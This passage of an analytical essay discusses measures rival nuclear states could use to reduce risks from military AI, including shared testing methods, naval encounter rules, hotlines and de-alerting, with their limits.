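States could share their safety methods and keep the results secret. SIPRI proposes common frameworks for assessing AI risks and compares them to past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. B could describe how it tests its software for false alarms without revealing the false-alarm rate. A would learn less than it would from an audit, but copying the tests might improve A's own software, which would also make B safer.

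Rules for encounters between rival forces limit what people do around the software without restricting the software itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their ships and aircraft at sea in 1972, and on avoiding dangerous military activities more generally in 1989. China, France, Russia and the United States have also joined a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters. SIPRI suggests that similar rules could cover AI-enabled surveillance and uncrewed vessels. They might apply, for example, to Australian, British and American tests of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

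A could see whether B's aircraft and surface ships obeyed a rule to keep their distance, even if it knew nothing about their software. Compliance would be much harder to check underwater, where such a rule might be most useful for protecting missile submarines. To accuse B of following one of A's submarines too closely, A would have to reveal that it had detected the pursuit. States might also refuse to limit surveillance they consider essential, especially if they think their rival will cheat.

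Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on another for cyber incidents in 2013. SIPRI suggests bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations and thinks they could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. AI-generated fake videos and other disinformation spread widely during those countries' conflict in May 2025. An official who could quickly ask the other side about a video, or about a drone that had crossed the border by mistake, might prevent a dangerous response.

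A hotline call helps only if the other side answers and the caller has some reason to believe what he hears. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a prompt answer may not help a president with seven minutes to decide much, because an attacker would also say that the alarm was false. Hotlines are likely to help more in slower incidents, when officials have time to check the explanation against other evidence.

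The last group of measures would allow more time for decisions, making ignorance of the other side's AI use less dangerous without reducing it. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) notes that India has sponsored a UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998 and has long called for taking weapons off high alert.

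Inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warhead attached, or that warheads were in storage far from their launchers, but they could not as easily confirm a delay written into software, which engineers might remove. Critics of taking weapons off alert also warn that a state might put them back on alert during a crisis, and that its rival could think it was preparing to attack. If a state has a small arsenal, its stored warheads might be attractive targets.

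A government can also gain time without its rival's agreement by making its own forces and command links harder to destroy. B would not have to trust A's description of such a change if it could see A buying submarines instead of more missiles suited to a first strike.
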